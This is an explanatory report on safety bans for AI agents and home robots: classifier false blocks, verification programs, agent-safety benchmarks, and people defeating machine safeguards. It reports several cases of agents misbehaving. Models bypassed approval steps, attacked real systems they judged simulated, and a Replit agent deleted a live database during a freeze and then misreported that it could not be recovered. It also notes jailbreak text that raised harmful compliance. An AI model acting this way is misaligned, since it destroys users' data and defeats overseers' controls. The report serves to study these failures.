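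Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The test report interprets the high-school result as a failure to tell research from ordinary teaching, but blocking a question about why tall giraffes survive correctly applied this very broad rule. Under that rule, the seven medical questions that got through look more like tasks the classifier missed. The harmless work was lost because Anthropic drew the category so broadly, and a more accurate classifier for the same category would have blocked even more of it.

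The sample is also small. The difference between blocking 15 of 15 biology questions and 11 of 15 virology questions could be due to chance, and zero blocks in 45 questions is compatible with a true block rate of about 6%. The computer-security questions tested knowledge, so they are weak evidence about requests to write or run code.

Security workers reported many problems with Fable's safeguards. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, quoted in SC Media, found that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. The veteran researcher Matt Suiche said that asking for "secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards. The problem predates Fable. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked in April after asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, about new options for git hooks, scripts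 that run automatically when a programmer saves a change.

Some of these blocks were deliberate as well. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones slip past. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At the end of June, it added a classifier to stop a reported way around the safeguards and acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

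Anthropic later reported two large improvements. In one, in August, it rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to include detailed exemptions for harmless uses, then retrained the classifier on the new rules. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. If that reduction applied evenly to the 43 blocked questions, about six would remain blocked, but it is unlikely to be even because Anthropic mainly aimed to unblock everyday health and educational questions.

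The second improvement came with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a 60% reduction in cybersecurity false positives near the top, but further down describes it as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. These are different measures. Part of the drop came from allowing the model to look for vulnerabilities, which the earlier rule had barred intentionally. That change to the ban would reduce interventions even if the classifier made as many mistakes as before.

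Anthropic reports in the Fable 5.1 system card that it kept the wider safety margin and that the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. The product page for Fable 5.2 gives no false-block rate. A customer that needs one can run a few hundred of its ordinary requests through Fable and count the fallbacks.

### What the ban costs researchers and long jobs

Category bans hurt biologists the most. Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, but even after the August update, Anthropic said it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic offered scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project, but those in biology and chemistry remained limited to Opus-class models.

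The same company's results suggest what those researchers missed. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins that bind to chosen targets in the body, an early step in making many drugs. Across 12 targets, nearly half of its designs worked, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field. In Fable, requests like this go to Opus 5.

Researchers may now lose less by not having Mythos. On a later protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. For that work, a researcher with an exemption on the newest Opus would give up little by not having Mythos, but a researcher with no exemption can't rely on either score.

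Whether all this is a drawback of the ban depends on what Anthropic would have done without it. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the alternative to Fable was Opus for every request, not an unrestricted Mythos for everyone, so a user who gets Opus 5% of the time is still better off. Anthropic argues similarly, estimating that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

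The argument is convincing for the launch, because a biologist who fell back to Opus was no worse off than if Fable hadn't existed. It weakens once a narrower classifier is feasible, because the fair comparison is then between the broad ban and the narrow one, and every harmless request that only the broad ban blocks is a loss.

A block also disrupts an agent more than it disrupts someone typing questions. A person can rephrase, but an agent may be 80 steps into a job when a classifier stops it. If a classifier wrongly flags one step in 200, a job of 100 steps has a 39% chance of at least one interruption. According to the independent test of Fable 5, blocks in Claude Code appeared as hard errors, and one such error could halt a larger job that had delegated part of its work. Customers who build on Anthropic's programming interface have to set up the fallback to Opus themselves.

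### The same model with and without the ban

Because Fable and Mythos share a model, comparing them comes closer to isolating a ban's effect than the figures for browser agents do.

Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive cybersecurity tasks with the classifiers set to block responses. Fable made no progress on any of them, although the same model without those safeguards was Anthropic's strongest for this work. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers, so the result measures the ban's effect only on people who ask plainly. In a separate test, one of Anthropic's partners found that Fable 5 did not comply with any single harmful request about planning attacks, developing exploits or avoiding detection, even when the partner used any of 30 publicly known techniques for getting round safeguards. But in a brief test, the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards a technique for getting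 round them across many tasks.

Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The stricter safeguards therefore seem to have stopped the model from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it otherwise could, though chance may account for some of the gap. Opus 4.8 also finished some of the flagged tasks, so the classifiers probably interrupted more work than the gap in scores reflects. Some of those interruptions may have been correct, if the benchmark included tasks that the ban was meant to cover.

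Neither comparison measures harm in the world, because an attacker whom Fable refuses may use another model or do the work by hand.

### How Anthropic grants exceptions

Security workers can apply to have some of the safeguards relaxed. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access as of October 2026:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
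| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The requirements are stricter for more dangerous work. An individual who wants Defense access must prove their identity with a government-issued document and describe their security work. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses, must provide evidence of an established security programme and of the team's skill. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized access with the US government.

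Some activities stay banned at every level, including extortion, physical damage and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it fails. The classifiers may still block permitted work by approved users while Anthropic refines them.

The program suits established firms better than newcomers. A freelance tester can get Defense access in about two days but can't apply for Red Team access, which covers writing exploits. A small testing firm that lacks a recognised accreditation, membership or published finding must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. These rules are easy to check, but they will exclude some competent people whose work is harmless.

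They also verify the applicant better than the task. Anthropic generally can't tell from a request to break into a server whether the owner agreed. It relies on the applicant's word that tests are authorised, on security controls that make a stolen account less useful, and on stored data that lets it look for misuse afterwards. A firm needs separate approval to use its access in services for customers, and no firm can yet get approval for a product that lets customers prompt the model directly.

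Biology has a separate route, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Anthropic enrolled the first participants around the release of Fable 5.1 and had expanded the program by November. Accepted scientists get safeguards designed for professional research, but the cybersecurity restrictions still apply to them.

### Benchmarks that count harm and useful work

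Researchers have tried to measure software agents' harm, rule-following and task completion together, for the same reason that robot tests have to count false blocks as well as missed tasks.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure whether AI agents would carry out harmful tasks. It gave agents simulated tools and 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment. Agents scored higher for completing more of the harmful steps, so one that agreed to a task but did it badly scored lower than one that did it well. Each task also had a harmless counterpart that used similar tools, to test whether the agent could do that kind of work at all.

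In AgentHarm, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 48.9% of the malicious tasks and had a harm score of 48.4%. When the researchers added a standard text meant to bypass refusals, it refused only 13.6% and its harm score rose to 84.2%. GPT-4o is obsolete, but the test's design is still useful because it can distinguish a safe agent from an incompetent one. However, AgentHarm tests plainly malicious requests, while a category ban also blocks harmless tasks.

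*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) is closer to what a developer with a written ban needs. It gives web agents ordinary office tasks together with policies, such as asking for consent before deleting something. Its main measure, "completion under policy", counts a task only if the agent finishes it without breaking a policy. An agent that finished 60 of 100 tasks but broke a policy in 24 of those 60 would have an ordinary completion rate of 60% and a completion under policy of 36%. For the three agents in the original study, completion under policy averaged less than two-thirds of the ordinary rate.

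An agent can't raise that score by refusing, since unfinished tasks earn no credit. A developer who uses the score to evaluate a ban therefore needs a second set of tasks that the agent should refuse, and should report recall on those separately.

*OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a whole desktop computer, using 150 tasks divided among deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection and the model's own mistakes. A language model judged whether the agent finished each task and whether it acted safely. The models tested complied with many of the misuse requests. Separating the three sources of danger is useful because a ban might work well against one and do nothing about the others. Training an agent to refuse to send threatening emails, for example, won't stop it from deleting the wrong folder by mistake.

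By 2026 Anthropic was running ordinary capability tests with Fable's safeguards on. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, any task on which the safeguards intervened scored zero. Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of the tasks under that rule. Customers use the same score to compare models, so the rule gives the developer a reason to reduce false blocks. But correct blocks also score zero, so the result doesn't measure the ban's accuracy.

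Anthropic reports rule-following separately. In its tests, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than Mythos 5 to ignore explicit constraints in pursuit of a user's goal, but it was still sometimes able to bypass approval steps and the classifiers that check an agent's actions when it works without supervision. The bypasses matter more for anyone relying on permission prompts, because a prompt is only useful if the agent can't get around it.

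### Agents that misjudge the situation or ignore the rule

An agent can know a rule and still break it because it is wrong about the circumstances. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations. The models had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

A rule against attacking real systems depends on the agent correctly judging whether a system is real, and an agent with a task to finish may wrongly decide that a system is simulated because that lets it continue. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its predecessor to justify its actions by reasoning that a situation was a simulation. That should make such failures rarer, but running the agent on a test machine with no connection to the outside world keeps it from attacking outside systems even if it judges wrongly.

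An agent can also break a rule that needs hardly any interpretation. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, which runs an online programming service. He had declared a freeze, forbidding the agent to make further changes without permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then incorrectly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored.

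The freeze was a category ban on changes, but it existed only as an instruction in the conversation. The agent was still connected to the live database and had permission to delete from it. A confirmation step inside the same conversation could have failed in the same way if the agent had skipped it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development databases from the live ones that customers use, and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. An agent that ignores a freeze can then destroy only the development database, unless someone has left the live database's password where the agent can read it from its terminal.

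## What people do when a task is barred

After a refusal, the user still needs a carrot sliced or a bill paid. Some users give up, and others find another way to get the task done. A barred task that a person or another machine does anyway is a displaced task. How much harm the ban prevents depends largely on what users do instead.

| Response | Effect on harm |
|---|---|
| Give up | The machine can't hurt anyone, but the user loses the benefit, which may be a garnish or a dose of medicine |
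| Do it by hand | The risk passes to the user, who may have wanted a robot because the task is hard for them |
| Hand it to a human operator | A person's judgement replaces the model's, but the robot's hand is the same |
| Reword or split the request | The user takes over the dangerous step, or the machine does it without recognising it |
| Use a less restricted product | A machine with fewer safeguards does the task, out of the developer's sight |
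| Disable the safeguard | The same machine does the task, perhaps without its other protections |

### Asking again, remote operators and other products

Splitting a request can be the safest response to a ban. Someone making soup can cut the carrots themselves and have the robot wash them first and fetch the pan. They keep most of the help without having the robot handle a knife.

People often rephrase a request when a machine seems to misunderstand them, so many retries after a refusal are innocent, but each one gives the system another chance to miss a barred task. If the system had a 90% chance of rejecting each wording, independent of the others, it would reject all three of a user's attempts only 73% of the time. The true figure should be higher because real attempts aren't independent, and a model that recognises a bread knife once will probably recognise it again. Even so, a recall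 test that uses one request per task overstates how many barred tasks the system stops when users retry.

Some users also try to trick the model. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that the company released a test of resistance to this, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, in November. The company separately gave resistance figures of 99.5% for Gemini 4 Argon and 82% for the older Gemini Robotics ER 2, but the article does not identify the 99.5% as a score on the new test.

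The developer itself may sell the help of remote operators, as 1X does with the experts who guide NEO through unfamiliar chores. Whether an operator makes a barred task safe depends on the reason for the ban. If the planner can't tell a steak knife from a table knife, a person looking through the camera probably can. But if the robot's grip is unreliable, the knife can still slip when a person is steering. AutoRT's operators failed at 18% of their tasks even though they were on site. Remote operators also see problems after a delay. A developer that lets operators do barred tasks should record them as robot attempts, because the robot still physically carries out the task.

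A user whose robot refuses a dangerous task could also switch to a product that will at least try it. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a September test in which three AI models controlled real two-armed robots. Across 300 trials of five hazardous tasks, the testers recorded 22 explicit safety refusals, 20 of which came from one model refusing one task.

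The substitute may also be worse at the job. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five Claude models in charge of a simulated robot in everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when the scenarios were only text, but as robot controllers they often misunderstood their surroundings. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary homes.

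It is hard to find out how many people switch to another product. A developer can see that a user stopped asking, but not whether they gave up, did the task by hand or opened another company's app. Anthropic avoids part of this problem by sending most of Fable's flagged requests to an older Claude model, where it can still count them. Switching is probably a bigger problem for software bans than for robot bans, because few owners of a $20,000 robot will buy a second one to slice carrots, while changing the model behind a coding agent can take a minute.

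### Defeated guards on metalworking machines

The best evidence on people who disable safeguards comes from factories. Many metalworking machines have a guard, such as a door or fence, with a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the guard. Workers sometimes bypass or remove these devices so the machine will run without protection.

*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) investigated this practice for HVBG, then the association of Germany's industrial accident insurers. The full results, available from HVBG's successor, DGUV, include 940 general questionnaires. Inspectors and workplace safety specialists completed about 65% of them, and other people attending the insurers' training courses completed the rest.

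*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports that respondents thought, on average, that workers had defeated almost 37% of protective devices, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. These figures are estimates by people who know factories, not counts of devices. Safety specialists who worked inside the companies estimated a lower share, just under a third.

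The researchers also collected details of 202 actual cases, which inspectors found on routine visits or heard about from staff. This sample over-represents tampering that is easy to see, but inspectors could ask the operators why they had tampered.

Most of the reasons were about getting the work done. In the general questionnaire, 43% of the answers were about time: working faster (22%), pressure to perform (14%) or raising output (7%). Operators of the 202 machines also wanted to see the workpiece, which a guard often hid. Where people had defeated a guard to run the machine automatically or set it up, 30–40% of the machines had no safe way to do that work with the guard in place.

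Because 58% of the machines dated from 1995 or later, old equipment was not the main reason people defeated the guards. Defeating a guard took about 12 minutes on average, and nearly 60% of the companies tolerated it. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's technicians had shown the customer how to do it.

In 69% of cases, people who had defeated a guard for one job left it that way when the machine went back to automatic running. This is worrying for anyone relying on a ban, because a guard that obstructed one task stopped protecting people during all the others. The machines in the sample had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, although tampering may not have caused all of them.

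Operators also thought the practice was safer than inspectors did. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), operators rated the added danger at 2.53 on average and inspectors at 4.23. The researchers explain the difference by suggesting that people who work every day without an accident at a machine that has been tampered with come to believe that accidents don't happen. Another 5% of operators didn't know that anyone had tampered with their machine. A household has the same problem if one person turns off a robot's rule about knives and doesn't tell the babysitter.

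DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a later survey that repeated some of the questions across all industries. The 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals, estimated that safeguards had been defeated on 27.2% of machines. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 37%, which was a share of protective devices, not machines, and covered only metalworking. In wood and metal processing, the later estimate was 39.6%. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), an account of the same survey, puts the resulting injuries at about 10,000 a year.

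Nearly half of respondents (45.4%) said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards such as doors, compared with 14.9% for devices such as light barriers. DGUV attributes the difference to light barriers getting in the way less. Respondents most often named fault-finding (63.3%) as a task that led people to defeat a safeguard, followed by setting up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). All three usually require someone to watch a moving part closely.

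Where managers tolerated the practice, 36.8% of respondents reported an accident resulting from it, compared with 17.9% where managers didn't. Companies that tolerated it may also have differed in other ways, so tolerance might not account for the whole gap.

Factory workers have production targets and households don't, so the 37% figure isn't a sound forecast for home robots. The workers' reasons for bypassing safeguards apply better to homes. They bypassed guards most for work that the guards made slow or impossible, and they bypassed less obstructive safeguards less often.

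### How ISO 14119 assesses the incentive

Engineers have turned this finding into a design procedure. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), better known as ISO 14119, is the international standard for interlocks, the switches that stop a machine when its guard is open. It has a clause on minimising the motivation to defeat them. The assessment method comes from IFA, the German accident insurers' research institute. IFA's *A new app* (2018) describes software that applies it, in roughly these steps:

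1. List the machine's operating modes, its protective devices and every task that people do in each mode.
2. Check whether the mode permits the task.
3. Check whether someone can do the task without defeating the device.
4. List what a worker would gain by defeating it, such as speed or a better view, and rank the gains.

If the answer at step 2 or 3 is no, IFA treats the machine as unsafe, however small the gains at step 4. Even a minor gain shows that an incentive exists.

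The task-by-task approach is important because the same guard can cause no trouble in one job and be maddening in another. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* tested a related tool with 72 possible incentives to bypass safeguards and found that the incentives could differ enormously between activities. Some safeguards even make a machine unusable. The engineer Franco Tomei writes in *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices* (2012) that companies had called him in at least twice to review such machinery.

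ISO 14119 was not written for language models, but a developer can ask the same questions about a category ban. Here they are for the rule against handling exposed blades:

| Task | Can the user get it done with the rule in force? | Gain from getting round the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe a counter with scissors at the far end | Yes, the robot does it | None |
| Unload a cutlery basket with a steak knife in it | Yes, after taking the knife out | A few seconds |
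| Slice vegetables, for a user with strong hands | Yes, by hand | Some time each day |
| Slice vegetables, for a user with weak hands who lives alone | Perhaps not | A home-cooked meal |

The rule is the same in the last two rows, but the user in the last row has far more reason to look for a way around it. A developer that tests only with healthy adults would miss this difference.

DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for designers, recommends removing the incentive to defeat a safeguard where possible, making the safeguard harder to defeat, and detecting when someone has defeated it. For the user with weak hands, removing the incentive might mean providing an enclosed vegetable chopper that the robot can load. The blade rule permits this because a closed, rigid cover surrounds the blade. Someone still has to wash the chopper, so the developer needs to check that job too.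 The guide also recommends involving the machine's operators in the assessment, which for a home robot means the people who live with it.

### How often people approve what an agent asks

A confirmation prompt is meant to obstruct people less than a ban, but it works only if they read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

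Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and they knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

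Auto mode, which has a separate classifier check commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer protecting a real database. Anthropic also sells the product. But neither point easily explains why the rejection rate fell as testers saw more prompts.

People pay attention to some requests for approval. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents to them. Plans come up less often than commands, and rejecting one changes what the user gets. A robot that asks once, before it starts cooking, whether it may work near a child will probably get a more considered answer than one that asks before every movement.

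Programmers also disable the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about terminal commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and almost all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because prompts made its engineers more likely to skip the checks entirely.

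Like the machine operators, these users have a reason to remove a safeguard that interrupts routine work, and a broad exception then covers dangerous work too. Auto mode reduces the problem by ignoring the broadest of these rules while it is on, and it also interrupts less. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

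Auto mode includes a category ban. Its classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. Running the command by hand takes only that task outside auto mode's protections, whereas leaving auto mode removes the classifier from everything the agent does next. A developer that offers both options should make it easier to run the command by hand than to leave auto mode.

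### Risk compensation

Even if nobody evades a ban, people may take more risks because they feel protected by it. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman studied the car safety equipment that US regulators had begun to require in the 1960s, including seat belts, and concluded that drivers had responded by driving less carefully. He estimated that additional deaths among pedestrians and others offset virtually all the lives saved inside cars. This response to protection is now called risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect.

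Later research has generally found less of this tendency to take more risks when protected. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used US data on seat-belt use and found that belts reduced traffic deaths overall, though by less than the government's road-safety agency had assumed. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. In 2019 Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of bicycle helmets, and 18 found no support for the idea that people ride more dangerously with a helmet on. Three had mixed results, and the two that supported the idea came from the same laboratory.

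The machine operators removed their guards because the guards got in their way. This is a different problem from the one Peltzman described, in which drivers kept their protection and drove faster. A ban could cause either response. A user who wants sliced carrots may look for a way around the ban, while a parent who never asks for carrots may start leaving a knife on the counter after hearing that the robot won't touch knives.

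The car and helmet studies give no reason to assume that such carelessness would cancel a ban's benefit. They are also an imperfect guide, because a seat belt protects a driver who takes risks, whereas a ban is meant to keep the robot from doing a risky task at all, such as using a knife. But if the system fails to recognise one barred task in ten, a parent who has stopped watching won't be there to step in when the robot attempts that task. A developer can test whether a ban makes people less watchful by telling only half the households in a trial about it and comparing how closely the two groups supervise the robot.

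### Forecasting where the tasks go

A developer can forecast displacement by listing the alternatives, ranking them by danger, and estimating the share of refused requests that would go to each. Multiplying each alternative's share by its injury rate and adding the results gives the fallback harm used in the earlier estimate of a ban's net effect.

One example is a home robot that refuses to cut vegetables for a user with weak hands. The 0.3 for a helper is the earlier rough estimate of emergency visits per 100,000 knife uses in the United States. All the other figures are invented, including the tenfold increase in danger assumed for weak hands.

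| Alternative, most dangerous first | Share of refusals | Injuries per 100,000 attempts | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the safeguards or use a robot without them | 5% | 20 | 1.00 |
| Have a remote operator steer the robot | 5% | 6 | 0.30 |
| Cut the vegetables by hand | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| Eat something else | 15% | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Ask a relative or carer | 15% | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Buy ready-cut vegetables | 35% | 0.1 | 0.04 |

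The total is about 2.2 injuries per 100,000 refusals. If the robot would cause 10 when allowed to cut vegetables with its other safeguards working, the ban prevents 7.8. The most popular alternative contributes almost nothing to the injuries that remain. Nearly half of them come from the 5% of refusals that lead someone to disable the safeguards or use an unprotected robot. If those users bought ready-cut vegetables instead, the total would fall to 1.2.

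A ban that prevents injuries for the average user can add them for someone with fewer alternatives. Suppose a user lives alone and can't get ready-cut vegetables, so the 50% of refusals that went to shops and helpers become cutting by hand. This user's total rises to 3.6 injuries per 100,000, but the ban still helps because the robot would cause 10. If a better robot causes only 2, and 4 with its safeguards disabled, the total under the ban is 2.8 for this user and 1.4 for the average user. The ban then still prevents some injuries for the average user but adds some for this one, who most wanted the robot's help.

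The share of people who respond in each way is the hardest part to estimate. A developer can ask people what they did the last time they couldn't manage the task, then run a trial in which participants note what they did after each refusal. The developer can count from logs how often someone changed a setting or called an operator, but not how often someone picked up a knife and did the task themselves. Few people will readily admit to disabling a safeguard, so responses should be anonymous. The German researchers left identifying details of companies out of their questionnaires for this reason.

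### Is a ban that people can evade worth having?

One view is that a ban doesn't have to stop everyone to be useful. A robot may pick up a knife because it misheard an instruction, because its planner chose a bad step or because a child asked for one. Nobody in these cases is trying to get around a rule, so even a weak ban could prevent an injury. It also stops people who want to try something silly but won't spend ten minutes getting around the ban. The German estimates partly fit this view. Workers had defeated more than a third of the guards, but the rest presumably still stopped machines when someone opened a door.

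The opposing view is that people who often evade a ban learn to treat safeguards as obstacles. The evidence for this is mixed. Machine operators left guards off after finishing the job they had removed them for, and coding testers rejected fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. These results show that people get used to working without a particular protection or approving a particular kind of request, but not that someone who evades a knife rule will go on to ignore a rule about hot pans. A developer could test that by comparing how often people override the other rules in homes where the knife rule causes many refusals and in homes where it causes few.

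The damage from evasion also depends on how the developer builds the override. If the only way to get carrots sliced is a developer mode that also turns off the force limit, a household annoyed by one rule can end up turning off every protection in the kitchen. A developer can instead keep the force limit in the controller, where household settings can't change it, and have the knife rule switch back on after each task. The household would then have to decide again the next day whether to lift the rule, and a babysitter would get a robot with its rules in place.

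## Replacing a ban with conditions

When many users keep getting around a ban, the developer may do better to replace it with conditions under which the task is allowed. "Nothing near people" is the easiest ban to convert, because engineers already have a formula for the minimum safe distance.

### Calculating a safe distance

Some industrial robots share a room with workers and use speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track people and the robot stops before anyone can reach it. The formula for the minimum distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots. According to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2 moved it into a binding annex. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation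 in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give it as:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sp, the protective separation distance: if a person comes closer than this, the robot may not stop in time
- Sh, how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops
- Sr, how far the robot moves before it starts to brake
- Ss, how far the robot moves while braking
- C, how far a part of the body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it
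- Zd, the possible error in the person's measured position
- Zr, the possible error in the robot's own measured position

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that is moving towards them at 0.5 metres per second. For a small industrial arm, *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives realistic values for the other terms: 0.08 seconds to react, 0.15 seconds to stop, 8 centimetres for C and 2 centimetres for each position error.

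The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a humanoid. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a Unitree G1, which took up to a second to come to a balanced stop. They put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds, including detection and signalling. Both columns assume steady braking and the same sensors.

| Term | Calculation | Arm | Humanoid |
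|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | 1.6 × (reaction time + stopping time) | 0.37 m | 1.76 m |
| Sr | 0.5 × reaction time | 0.04 m | 0.05 m |
| Ss | 0.5 × stopping time ÷ 2 | 0.04 m | 0.25 m |
| C | Fixed | 0.08 m | 0.08 m |
| Zd + Zr | Fixed | 0.04 m | 0.04 m |
| **Sp** | Sum | **0.57 m** | **2.18 m** |

The person's walking accounts for about two-thirds of the distance the arm needs. Halving the robot's speed would shorten it by only 4 centimetres if the stopping time stayed the same, so a developer gains more from faster sensors and brakes. The humanoid needs 2.2 metres on every side, which is most of a small kitchen, so for someone in a one-room flat the condition would be almost the same as a ban.

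Anyone judging such a rule should check what walking speed it assumes. The arm study used 0.8 metres per second because its workspace was small. That speed would cut the arm's distance here to 0.38 metres. A child running at 3 metres per second would need 0.89 metres from the arm and 3.7 metres from the humanoid.

The formula also comes from a different setting from the home. In *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, Marvel and Norcross describe sensors outside the robot that monitor a fixed work area. A home robot usually has to carry its sensors with it, and a door or the robot's own arm can block their view of a person. Hartmann and colleagues note that Part 1 of ISO 10218 excludes consumer products, healthcare robots and service robots for the public. A home-robot developer can use the formula, but doing so doesn't make the robot compliant with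 that standard.

### Slowing down, stopping and sitting

A robot can slow down when a person comes near instead of stopping outright. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner with two zones. The robot starts to slow when someone crosses the outer boundary, slows evenly as they get closer, and stops when they cross the inner one. If the boundaries were at 1.57 and 0.57 metres, a robot that normally moves at 0.5 metres per second would move at 0.25 when a person was 1.07 metres away.

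This kind of condition can slow work only a little. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a stop zone that grew as the robot sped up and shrank as it slowed. Production took 11% longer than it would have if the robot had never stopped for anyone. A ban on working near people would have stopped the robot whenever people were nearby.

Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that ordinary distance sensors can't distinguish a person from a delivery cart, so the robot stops for both. They propose using thermal cameras so that it can keep working near carts. This would save time, but if the system misclassified a person in thick clothing as a cart, the robot would let them come too close. Stopping for everything loses some working time but doesn't require the robot to identify what is nearby, so it is the better starting point for a rule that replaces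 a ban.

Robots also respond differently when someone comes too close. Gemini Robotics ER 2 brings the robot to what Parada calls a safe stop. In *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, Tangermann (2026) reports that Digit 5, a humanoid Agility Robotics introduced in September, can move out of the way, stand still or lower itself to a seated position. The company's technology chief says the choice depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects.

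A humanoid has good reason to sit. An industrial arm is usually safe once its power is off, but a walking humanoid falls over. Ding and colleagues add that stopping too abruptly can also topple it, and that a robot in mid-step generally has to put its foot down before it can stand still. A seated robot has less far to fall and probably needs less active balancing. But sitting down takes time, and a robot that sits in a narrow hallway may block the way out.

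ER 2 and Digit 5 therefore solve different parts of the problem. ER 2 is a model that can run on many bodies, so whether its "safe stop" is safe depends on the body. A developer who writes "stop if anyone comes within two metres" should also specify the robot's final posture and what happens to anything it is holding.

### When the task requires touch

A distance rule can't make it safe for a robot to brush someone's hair, because the robot would stop before it reached them. ISO/TS 15066 has another method for contact, called power and force limiting. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that the robot may touch a person while moving if the energy it transfers stays below a limit. The limit depends on the part of the body, and it sets a maximum speed:

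maximum speed = √(2 × energy limit ÷ m), where 1/m = 1/(robot's moving mass) + 1/(mass of the body part)

Under a hypothetical limit of 0.5 joules, an arm with a moving mass of 4 kilograms could touch a 40-kilogram torso at up to 0.52 metres per second. If the arm picked up a 4-kilogram object, the maximum speed would fall to 0.39 metres per second. The robot therefore needs information about its load as well as about the person it might touch.

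Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-2 now lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. It distinguishes a bump, after which the body part can move away, from clamping, which traps it. These limits suit accidental bumps on a factory floor better than the deliberate contact involved in caring for someone. A razor can cut at a speed that would be harmless for a padded robot arm, and a spoon can choke someone without hitting them hard. A robot that helps someone out of bed has to apply a large force for several seconds. Part 1 of the standard excludes equipment for lifting people.

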